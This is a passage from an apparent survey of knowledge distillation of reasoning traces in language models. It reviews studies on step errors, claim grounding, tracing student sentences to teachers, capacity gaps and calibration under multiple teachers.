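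Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that a correct answer places few constraints on the reasoning steps. The answer key identifies one option out of four, whereas the trace contains claims about symptoms, mechanisms and alternative diagnoses. If the answer is D, a false reason for rejecting C doesn't lower the score. Agent C's errors in the pens example had to cancel out for the answer to be right, but a medical trace can contain several errors that don't cancel out and still end in the right answer. A capable student can therefore learn to write like the teacher without having the knowledge to get each claim right.

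The pattern of improved answers is consistent with this. Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right votes into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159 corrected cases, the right option was already the untrained student's second most common choice. The average accuracy of single attempts rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. A modest change in which option the student favours can correct many votes, even if the student has learned little new medicine. The steps also got worse on these questions, by an average of 19.3 points where the right option had been in second place.

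To test whether the student picks an answer first and then writes reasoning to support it, Jiang and colleagues stopped each trace after every step, added the words "The answer is (" and read off the probabilities of the options. Before any reasoning, the untrained student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the trained student. The trained student also settled on its answer later, after an average of 1.69 steps instead of 1.35. Training therefore made the student less likely to settle on an answer before reasoning, which agrees with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that distilled models often change their first answer. But the traces average about seven steps, so much of the text probably still comes after the answer is settled.

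Reasoning written to reach a known answer seems to explain part of the rise in step errors. When the teacher repeatedly failed a training question, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked for reasoning that led there. This produced only 870 of the 20,356 traces, but retraining without them reduced the rise in step errors on 500 questions from 16.0 to 11.8 points. The hints may not account for all of that difference, since these were also the questions the teacher found hardest, and each student was trained only once.

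In Lee and colleagues' experiments, such traces did not lower multiple-choice accuracy, but the medical result suggests that they can still damage the reasoning steps in ways an accuracy score would not show. A filter that checks each step might not remove these traces either, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a trace can be plausible at every step and still teach a bad habit. They suggest testing the teacher before training a student, by measuring how much more often the teacher states the answer in the first fifth of a trace when it has been shown that answer. Across eight models, this increase had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy later lost in training.

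### Where the steps did not get worse

Jiang and colleagues trained other students on the same teacher's traces and tested each on 500 MedQA questions, with one answer per question.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
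| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The larger Qwen students had smaller increases, perhaps because they know more of the medicine needed to write in the teacher's style. Mistral-7B improved on both measures. Jiang and colleagues think it started out so weak that the traces taught it medicine it lacked. But the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of Mistral's steps after training, up from 0.1%. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after, so the improvement in its steps is doubtful.

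A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised Qwen3-8B's vote accuracy less, to 78.8%, and its step error rate less, to 41.1%. This is only weak evidence that a student makes more errors when it imitates a teacher far above its own level, because the two teachers' students had almost the same step error rate when Hunyuan rated them, 26.4% with the weaker teacher and 26.0% with the stronger one. By Kimi's count, the weaker teacher's student wrote only 6% more wrong steps than the untrained model, and most of the increase in its error rate came from writing fewer correct steps.

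Outside medicine, the results were milder. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a separately trained student's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%, while its share of wrong steps fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to short explanations closely tied to the answer, and to a student that had little left to learn. On GSM8K, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The teacher's own share was 8.8%, so its steps were a worse example to learn from than those the student wrote before training. The student's share rose mostly because it wrote fewer correct steps, down from 10,822 to 6,415, while the number of wrong steps barely changed, from 781 to 818.

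*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) also supports the idea that the task matters. It tests DeepSeek-R1 and students trained on its traces on questions that require several linked facts. Almost all correct final answers came from traces in which every link was correct and none was unnecessary. If a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director, getting the director wrong will usually make the answer wrong too. Filtering traces by their final answers should therefore work better on these questions than on medical questions with four options. The 70-billion-parameter student did about as well as R1 or better, whereas errors by smaller students more often led to wrong answers.

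### Claims that a document can settle

On-policy distillation doesn't avoid the problem. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a single 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to answer questions about scientific papers. Each question comes with the relevant paper, so an evaluator can check each claim in the student's response against the paper's text.

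They also edited the documents, each time changing one fact that determined the answer, along with every later mention of it, and leaving the question unchanged. A student that uses the document should then change its answer. The column "kept old answer" gives the share of originally correct answers that the student repeated after the edit.

| Training | Accuracy, original document | Accuracy, edited document | Kept old answer | Claims supported |
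|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Traces that passed an answer filter | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| On-policy, with paired documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |
| On-policy, with the key passage marked for the teacher | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |

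In the first four rows, accuracy on the original documents rises, but every measure of whether the student uses the evidence gets worse. Experts who checked a separate set of claims found that the share without proper support rose from 28.5% to 38.3% after on-policy distillation. The student's tendency to keep an old answer grew most on questions where the untrained student already favoured that answer without seeing the document. The student may be learning to rely more on its memory, which helps when its memory is right.

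The paired-document method trains the student on both versions of each document. Let s(a, d) be the average log probability per token that the student gives to answer a after reading document d. If document 0 supports answer a₀ and document 1 supports a₁, the method adds

L_pair = max(0, m − s(a₀, 0) + s(a₁, 0)) + max(0, m − s(a₁, 1) + s(a₀, 1))

where m is a margin, set to 0.2. If the student reads document 0 and gives the right answer a score of −0.5 and the other answer −0.6, the first term is 0.1. It reaches zero only when the right answer leads by 0.2. A student that ignores the document would give both answers the same scores each time and could never bring both terms to zero. The method recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on edited documents.

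Marking the key passage for the teacher worked better still and raised every measure above the untrained student's. Someone has to find that passage for every training question, but the result shows that training can improve both the student's answers and the support for its claims. The information given to the teacher while it scores the student makes a large difference.

### Students with several teachers

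*AgentArk* provides the most direct evidence on the quality of reasoning traces from students trained on multi-agent discussions. Its three training methods range from copying traces to rewarding individual steps. Luo and colleagues sampled 100 examples from each dataset and had a language model, InternLM-2.5-20b-chat, score the reasoning on four qualities, with higher scores being better.

| Quality | Untrained | Copying traces | Copying varied traces | Step rewards |
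|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the problem into steps | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.23 |
| Checking intermediate results | 2.41 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Locating errors | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Coherence | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.96 |

Luo and colleagues write that step rewards scored highest on all four qualities, but in their table copying varied traces did slightly better at breaking problems into steps and at locating errors. The two methods are practically tied on checking intermediate results, so step rewards clearly lead only on coherence. This matters because copying varied traces takes far less compute.

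The scores also measure whether a trace looks careful, which is different from whether its steps are true. In the paper's example, the student works out that a girl has 5 green, 10 blue, 9 pink and 3 yellow eggs, or 27 in total, then repeats the calculation and declares its reasoning correct. The answer is right, but repeating a calculation is a poor way to find a mistake in it, and a judge that looks for checking behaviour may still reward the repetition.

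The test scores give another reason for caution. The quality scores probably come from Qwen3-0.6B, the student used for another measurement in the same table. After training on GSM8K discussions with step rewards, that student's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 41.93% to 42.84%. After copying traces, it fell to 39.04%, although the score for checking intermediate results rose by more than a point. If these are the same students, they learned to write as if they were checking their work without catching many more errors.

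Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, ran a small experiment in which people, rather than a model, read the traces. The students were very small, with 64 million parameters, and were trained to judge claims and answer queries using restaurant reviews. Three teachers answered separately, without discussing the questions, and a filter removed responses whose verdict was probably wrong. Annotators then read 20 outputs per student that committed to an answer.

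| Training | Accuracy | Answer supported by evidence | Contains unsupported material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels, no teacher | 58.8% | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| One teacher | 38.0% | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Three teachers, no filter | 46.8% | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Three teachers, filtered | 66.0% | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The filter raised accuracy by 19 points, largely because the student became more willing to decline when the evidence was insufficient. Most of the answers it still gave contained unsupported material. Another version, which gave more weight to responses that seemed more likely to be correct, reached 63.4% accuracy, but none of its sampled answers were supported. Feng calls the audit inconclusive because it covers one training run and the samples contain different questions. It can't establish whether three teachers produce better or worse reasoning than one, but it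 shows that accuracy can rise substantially even when the explanations are very poor.

### Filtering the steps as well

Some methods try to remove bad steps before training. In *Learning from Committee* (2024), several teachers score one another's reasoning, and the student trains only on highly rated traces. The paper introduced this review because its teachers sometimes reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Beyond Answers* (2024) also uses several teachers, but shows each one the correct answer before it writes an explanation. This was meant to keep the reasoning valid, but the later medical results suggest it can do the opposite.

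*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) has one teacher write a short list of steps and then expand each step in a separate request. It screens the assembled solution for validity, consistency and completeness. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) selects earlier, while the solution is still being written. Each teacher proposes the next step, a scoring rule picks one, and all the teachers continue from there. This could stop an error before other steps build on it, but only if the scoring rule detects errors. Because the steps can come from different teachers, the finished trace may not match the reasoning of any single teacher.

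Strict filtering of the traces may be unnecessary if reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a model's accuracy after fine-tuning on flawed traces was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy after later training that rewarded correct answers. The paper suggests that developers can tolerate some wrong steps as long as the traces keep their structure. Its experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also discourages wrong steps. On the medical questions, rewarding the right option would do much less to discourage them.

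### What an audit of a multi-agent student would compare

None of these experiments measures how often a student trained on a discussion among teachers writes false steps. To find out what the discussion contributes, an audit would need to compare copies of the same student trained on a single teacher's traces, on traces that several teachers wrote independently, and on traces from those teachers' discussion. The training sets should match in size and length. An untrained copy would provide the baseline, as it did in the medical audit.

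The audit would also have to score each teacher separately. In an example from Sun and colleagues, three specialist teachers predicted the result of 1558 − 594 in the middle of a student's solution. The mathematics teacher favoured the correct result, 964, but the other two favoured 962. Comparing the student only with the majority would count a correct step as disagreeing with the teachers. Scoring the teachers before and after they read each other's work would show whether discussion removes false steps or spreads them, and whether the student copied an error or introduced it.

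Medical questions would be a good place to start, since an answer filter is weak there. Luo and colleagues have already trained students on discussions of MedMCQA questions. Jiang and colleagues used the same benchmark to audit their single-teacher student, and found that wrong steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5% with no gain in accuracy. Their 500-question audits typically had a margin of error of about ±2.4 points. The difference between one teacher and several could easily be smaller than that, so an audit would need more questions and more than one training run per student.

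Judging each step alone would not be enough. In the pens example, such a judge should flag agent C's "3 × 12 = 35" and "4 are faulty", but might accept "35 − 4 = 31" because the subtraction is correct. It could also miss a gap between two true steps. An audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) has the judge read the whole solution and find the earliest flaw, including skipped steps. That judge would stop at "3 × 12 = 35" and never count the second mistake. Using both methods would show how many statements are false and how many solutions are sound throughout.

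## Tracing where the student's reasoning comes from

An audit can find a false step without showing why the student wrote it. The student may have learned the mistake from its teacher, or it may have made the same mistake before training. In the medical audit, the trained student's steps were wrong almost three times as often as the teacher's, so copying can't explain most of the errors. Other studies try to identify which behaviors a student learned from its teacher and which it already had. They also try to separate ways of reasoning from writing style. Almost all of these studies cover students with only one teacher.

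### Comparing three models on each sentence

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, let a trained student answer new questions. They then feed its text to the teacher, to the student as it was before training, and to the trained student. Each model gives every sentence a probability, given all the text before it. For a sentence of n tokens this is the geometric mean

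p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which keeps long sentences comparable with short ones. Two thresholds, α and β, then sort the sentences into four categories. The probabilities in the table are invented examples, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.15.

| Category | Rule, applied in this order | Teacher | Original student | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three probabilities are within α of each other | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
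| Teacher | The teacher's exceeds the original student's by more than β | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Student | The original student's exceeds the teacher's by more than β | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Boosted | Everything else | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A boosted sentence is one that had about the same probability under the teacher and the original student, but that training made more likely. The researchers set α using ten annotators' judgements of which differences looked negligible. They chose β separately for each model and benchmark, between 0.1 and 0.2, to minimize overlap between the categories.

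The study covered two students of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter LIMO-v2, which had more than one teacher. The questions came from a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA-Diamond). Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. The paper shows the share of each type only as a curve from the start of the response to the end. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the student analyses the question and plans.

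In both R1 students, correct answers contained more teacher sentences than incorrect ones. Boosted sentences were more common in these two students' incorrect answers, but in LIMO-v2 they were more common in the later parts of correct answers. Boosted sentences also contained more checking and more changes of approach than shared or student sentences. This means the students could already check their work and change approach to some extent, and training made them do both more often, which did not always help.

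The categories depend on the original student's weaknesses as well as on the teacher. After about 4,000 tokens, almost every sentence the 7B student wrote counted as a teacher sentence. Its original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that, it probably finds any sensible continuation unlikely, so a sentence can count as the teacher's just because the original student has stopped working properly. But the real teacher still affects the labels. When Liu and colleagues compared a student taught by R1 with GPT-OSS-120B instead of R1, the share of teacher sentences fell.

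They also used the method to choose training data, picking for each question the response with the most teacher sentences. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice in four combinations of teacher and student. In the one combination where they tried other rules, average accuracy was 56.2% with a random choice, 57.9% with the longest response and 58.7% with the response with the most teacher sentences. Choosing by length alone therefore achieved about two thirds of that gain.

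None of this tests whether a sentence is true. Liu and colleagues define better reasoning as closer agreement with the teacher's probabilities. If agent C in the pens example were the teacher and a student learned to write "3 × 12 = 35", the method would correctly trace the sentence to C.

### Recognising a teacher by its manner

A student's writing can identify its teacher even when nobody examines the reasoning. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) framed this as picking the teacher from a list of candidates. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public students it tested, but failed for all seven when it could compare them only with R1's final answers and not its traces. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students reproduce their teacher's typical sequences of parts of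 speech, even after the formatting shared by the training texts is removed. A student could pick up these grammatical habits without being able to solve any new problem.

The student can also lose habits it had before training. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry traces from one teacher, Kimi K3. Before training, the student backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. Afterward it backtracked 0.27 times, close to the rate of 0.23 in the teacher's traces. But the teacher had seen the correct product of each reaction and had been told to write concisely under fixed headings, so the traces the student matched may not show how Kimi K3 reasons when it has to find the product itself.

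On-policy distillation may have the same bias towards style. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), the teacher's feedback was on average about 3.5 times as strong at style tokens as at mathematical tokens. Keeping only the feedback that agreed with the direction of the student's own earlier training did not reduce the ratio, which was 3.7. The ratio measures where the teacher and student differ, not what the student learns, because a large correction to a connecting word may matter less than a small correction to a number.

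For agents that use tools, manner includes the choice of actions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student that repairs software, with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used every kind of action the teacher used, but it shared only 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use when it succeeded and 19.3% when it failed. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could improve success, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak support.

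### Effort on the same problems

If a student has learned how its teacher reasons, we might expect it to think longest about the same problems as its teacher. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) test this against people in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first Chinese phrase describes someone who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk, fails, and forgets how he used to walk.

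They compared 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students of R1, and an instruction-tuned relative of each student. The tasks were arithmetic in numbers and in words, syllogisms, other logic problems, questions about relations, and everyday judgements about causes. Earlier research had recorded how long people took on each problem. For each model, Hu and colleagues calculated

r = correlation between log(tokens in the trace) and log(human response time)

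They also compared each model's pattern of effort with R1's, after adjusting for the average length on each task.

| | Correlation with human times | Similarity to R1's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | |
| Six students of R1 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Their six instruction-tuned relatives | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The students wrote about as much as R1 overall but spread the effort differently. They matched both people and R1 less well than did models that had never seen R1's traces, though the difference in similarity to R1 could be chance (p = 0.09). The students were still more accurate than those models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%.

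Hu and colleagues explain the result with what they call a linear inflation law. Students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as their relatives, and the paper concludes that they lengthen everything by a fixed factor, however hard the problem. This can't be the whole explanation. If C is the relative's length on a problem, then

log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C

Multiplying every length by the same factor would add a constant to each log length and leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34, so the extra length must vary between problems in a way that has little to do with how hard people find them.

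The comparison also doesn't strictly show what distillation removed. The 7B student was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Hu and colleagues compare it with the instruction-tuned version of that model, which was trained differently. And a token count doesn't show the content of the text.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, reach the opposite conclusion, that students do inherit their teachers' reasoning behaviour. They turn a trace into a tree of partial solutions and record how the model moves around it, by calculating, checking or backtracking. One of their measures compares how often each kind of move follows each other kind. For two tables of these frequencies, P and P′, it is

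similarity = 1 − JS(P ‖ P′)

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the tables are identical. A student that backtracks as often as its teacher can score well here even if it backtracks on the easy problems and the teacher on the hard ones. Zeng and colleagues note that their measures ignore what the steps say, and that a model that checks everything at the end can look like one that checks as it goes.

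Hu and colleagues' findings also seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues', but both studied the 7B student of R1, so the choice of student can't explain the conflict. The tasks differ, since one paper used competition and graduate-level questions and the other mostly short puzzles, but the measures differ more. If the student answers an easy sum and then writes twenty sentences of R1-style checking, R1 would assign each sentence a high probability given the checking before it, so each could count as a teacher sentence in Liu and colleagues' measure. In Hu and colleagues' measure, the same sentences would count as effort in the wrong place. Both findings could therefore hold if the student has learned what R1 writes next but not when R1 stops.

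### Attention and weights

Researchers can also look inside the models. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one, and some of them repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) used these heads to test whether a teacher and its student attend to the same sentences. The teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a student of R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers ran both models on 128 of the teacher's traces and scored each sentence by how much attention it received from later sentences.

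| Agreement between teacher and student | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of all sentences, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Ranking of all sentences, general knowledge | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the top five, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Overlap of the top five, general knowledge | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The figures for the rankings are rank correlations. The overlap is the number of sentences in both top fives divided by the number in either, so the increase in mathematics amounts to less than half a sentence. Most of the agreement was there before the student was trained on the teacher's traces, presumably because any competent model attends to certain sentences. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important sentences, but their comparison doesn't include a student trained on another model's traces, whose agreement with the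 teacher might have risen just as much. Both models also processed text that the teacher generated, so the test doesn't show what the student attends to in its own reasoning.

Studies of the weights have focused on hesitation, where a reasoning model writes "wait" or "let me recheck". *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a large set of separate features to approximate how reasoning training changed a 7B model. About 2.5% of the features were responsible for hesitation, and they relied largely on computation the model already had before that training. Removing them shortened responses by more than half and did not lower accuracy on three of four benchmarks. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that boosted sentences contain much of the checking.

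Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, studied much smaller students, with at most about 1 billion parameters. Their teachers were blends of a reasoning model's weights θ_R and a short-answer model's weights θ_I:

θ_teacher = (1 − λ) θ_R + λ θ_I

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher switches fairly suddenly from long monologues to short answers. Kim and colleagues trained students at six values of λ, for three such pairs of models. They used LoRA, which leaves the student's original weights unchanged and adds a small update to each layer, here with 16 directions. Students of the monologue-writing teachers shared about 5 to 8 of these directions, which students of the short-answer teachers mostly lacked.

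The researchers then removed these shared directions from students of the pure reasoning models and compared the effect with that of other removals. The table gives the percentage of hesitation words that remained.

| What they removed | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared directions | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Other directions | 68% | 51% | 118% |
| The largest parts of the update | 28% | 6% | 11% |
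| Random parts of the update | 29% | 4% | 24% |

The shared directions clearly matter, but in pair B a random removal of similar size had almost as much effect. In that pair, the directions may contain most of what the student learned. Adding the directions at double strength to a student taught by a short-answer teacher brought the hesitation back, but that student rarely finished an answer.

The manner of reasoning these students learned mostly hurt their performance. Their average score on competition mathematics fell from 26.9% before any training to 13.9% after learning from the pure reasoning models, and removing the shared directions raised it to 24.7%. The experiment therefore shows where the weights store a manner of reasoning, but it can't show where they would store a useful method, because the students hadn't learned one. Long traces did help the much larger student in Li, Cao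 and colleagues' experiment.

### Finishing a trace that another model began

Recoverability measures whether a student can use a correct trace. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a trace and let it finish four times from each point. The recoverability of trace y for student s is

R_s(y) = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / 12

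The study used 1,000 correct traces, 500 "fragile" and 500 "robust", classified by how well the smallest student initially did on them.

| Student | All traces | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

For the smallest student, the gap between robust and fragile traces fell from 66 points with a quarter of the trace revealed to 49 with half and 23 with three quarters. The student could often do the last steps of a solution even when it could not do the earlier ones.

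These students had not yet been distilled, although the paper's subtitle mentions distilled models, so the test shows which traces a student is ready to learn from, not what reasoning it adopted from them. The test also doesn't exclude questions that a student can answer without help, and the larger students can answer more of these. Because it scores answers, it can also fail a student whose reasoning is sound. For example, a student that was shown agent C's "3 × 12 = 35" and correctly subtracted the 5 faulty pens would answer 30 and fail.

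Li, Guo and colleagues did not measure how recoverability varies with the teacher. The closest they come is a comparison of two training signals, one from copying the teacher's written token and one from matching its full probabilities. With g₁ and g₂ for the directions in which these would change the student's output scores, the conflict at a token is

C = (1 − cos(g₁, g₂)) / 2

which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they are opposed. For the smallest student, conflict was higher on traces that it couldn't finish (a correlation of −0.52 with recoverability). Replacing a 4B teacher with an 8B one barely changed which traces had the most conflict for the 0.6B student (a rank correlation of 0.93) and changed it somewhat more for the 1.7B student (0.65). So the difficulty of a trace seems to depend more on the student than on the teacher, at least for two teachers from the same family scoring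 the same texts. A teacher with a different style of solution might change the picture.

### How much depth a small student can follow

The capacity gap is the idea that a teacher can be too advanced for its student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers. They recommended mixing long traces with short ones, or traces from a large teacher with traces from a small one.

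Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the gap exists but dispute how much it matters. The earlier experiments used only problems that both teachers had solved, which removes a strong teacher's advantage on hard problems. They also did not check whether the students had improved at all, and on those mathematics benchmarks most had not. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore used 15 reasoning tasks on which students lagged far behind, and included every problem that each teacher had solved. They counted a capacity gap when the weaker or briefer teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes but lost this advantage as the students grew.

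| Teachers compared | Tasks where distillation helped | Tasks with a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14B and 72B | 11 | 8 |
| Short traces and long traces | 10 | 2 |

Capacity gaps due to the teacher's size were thus common, while gaps due to the length of its traces were rare. When the teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger teacher's students still did as well as the weaker teacher's or better. Most of this advantage came from the additional problems the stronger teacher had solved, since it largely disappeared when both teachers' data covered the same problems. The individual results are noisy because each task had only about 100 test questions and usually one training run. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three runs each, no capacity gap appeared consistently across the runs.

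Even their student with half a billion parameters did better with the long-trace teacher, and it stayed ahead under every limit on response length that they tried. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' students of about the same size learned to produce long reasoning but not to end it. They were trained on solutions of 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, wrote 2,800 to 7,000 tokens themselves, and got stuck repeating text in 14 to 80% of their responses.

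The task probably explains part of this, because Kim and colleagues used competition mathematics and Kajitsuka and colleagues used puzzles such as tracking which objects people have swapped. The amount of training may explain more. Kim and colleagues had between 1,015 and 2,261 problems per teacher pair, while Griot and colleagues, whose 0.8B student did best on full traces, had about 283,000 per teacher. Using several teachers does not remove the limit, since a 0.6B student in Luo and colleagues' experiments gained nothing from more agents.

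### Dividing the credit among several teachers

When a student has several teachers, tracing a sentence means identifying which teacher it came from. Liu and colleagues tried this with LIMO-v2, whose training data came from R1 and QwQ-32B in unknown proportions. They ran their analysis twice, assuming R1 was the teacher in one run and QwQ-32B in the other. At each of the first 400 sentence positions, they subtracted the share of teacher sentences in incorrect answers from the share in correct answers, then added up the differences.

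| Assumed teacher | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9.41 | 7.09 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.66 | 7.88 |

Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that R1's traces helped more with science, where R1 is also the stronger model. But the evidence for R1's larger contribution is a difference of half a percentage point per position, since R1's 9.41 averages 2.4 points over 400 positions and QwQ's 7.66 averages 1.9. The two figures also use different definitions of a teacher sentence, because the threshold β on the science questions was higher for QwQ than for R1. And they don't divide credit between the teachers, since a sentence with a probability of 0.7 under each teacher and 0.3 under the original student counts in full for both.

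Such overlap is probably common. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), specialist teachers in mathematics, programming and following instructions all scored the same student-written tokens. On about 80% of the tokens, the paper's measure of disagreement was below 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.25 in probability. The paper concludes that conflict between teachers is unlikely to be the main obstacle to learning from all of them. The overlap also makes credit harder to trace, because most tokens would be about equally likely under any of the three teachers.

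Researchers can record each teacher's influence during training. *MOPD-Router* (2026), like Sun and colleagues' TrustMOPD, gives every teacher a weight at every token. A log of those weights would show which teacher pushed the student towards a given word in training, but not which teacher was responsible for a sentence the trained student writes in answer to a new question. A more direct test would be to retrain the student without one teacher's texts and check which of the original student's sentences become less likely.

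Reasoning is even harder to trace when it comes from a discussion. In the pens example, B's corrected solution is in B's words but relies on A's idea of multiplying. Comparing probabilities could at best identify which model was more likely to produce the wording. If A and B are copies of one model, as in many of the discussions used for training, the comparison can't show even that, because two copies that have read the same text give the same sentence the same probability.

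## Whether the student knows when it is likely to be wrong

Most users won't do the work of checking every step of an answer or tracing it to a teacher. If a student's confidence matched its accuracy, users could save that work for answers with low confidence. Disagreement among teachers indicates uncertainty, but the usual training methods pass little of that disagreement on to the student.

### Measuring calibration

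A model's confidence can be the probability it computes for an answer, a number it writes after the answer, or the share of its sampled answers that agree. Expected calibration error (ECE) works with any of these. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. With N answers in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|, summed over the bins

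Suppose a student answers 100 questions and states one of two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Some papers instead report average confidence minus overall accuracy, which here is only 0.78 − 0.71 = 0.07. This figure is lower because the student is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%, so the two errors partly cancel.

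A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the student were right 71% of the time and stated 71% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to check.

### What averaging hides

Suppose three teachers each give a probability of 0.6 that the answer to a question is "yes". On another question, they give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6 both times, so a student that learns from the average gets the same target for both questions. If the training label is the majority's answer, the student gets "yes" for both and doesn't learn the 0.6.

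Three teachers can average 0.6 because they are all uncertain and each give 0.6, or because they disagree and give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A student that answers 0.6 in both cases may still be perfectly calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that it has kept the group's disagreement. The difference matters to a user because in the second case at least one teacher is confident and wrong, and reading the teachers' reasons might settle the question.

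Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, tried to keep this information in a single student. They measure disagreement with entropy H, which is high when a distribution is spread over several answers and zero when it is certain of one:

disagreement = H(average of the teachers' distributions) − average of H(each teacher's distribution)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.67 − 0.67 = 0 for the teachers that all assign a probability of 0.6, and 0.67 − 0.38 = 0.29 for those that disagree.

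Their student outputs a positive number α_c for each possible answer c. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes the probabilities that a randomly chosen teacher might give. The average probability of answer c is α_c divided by the sum of all the α values, and a larger sum means that the teachers agree more closely. In the yes-or-no example, values of 60 and 40 describe teachers that all give about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.35, about the same as for 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If π_m is the distribution that teacher m gives, the loss is

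L = −average over questions and teachers of log Dirichlet(π_m; α)

so the student learns from each teacher's distribution separately instead of from their average.

The teachers were 100 image classifiers that started from different random weights and never communicated. The table gives the ECE on three sets of images.

| Image set | One network | Average of all 100 | Student of the average | Student of the spread |
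|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.3% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 7.2% |

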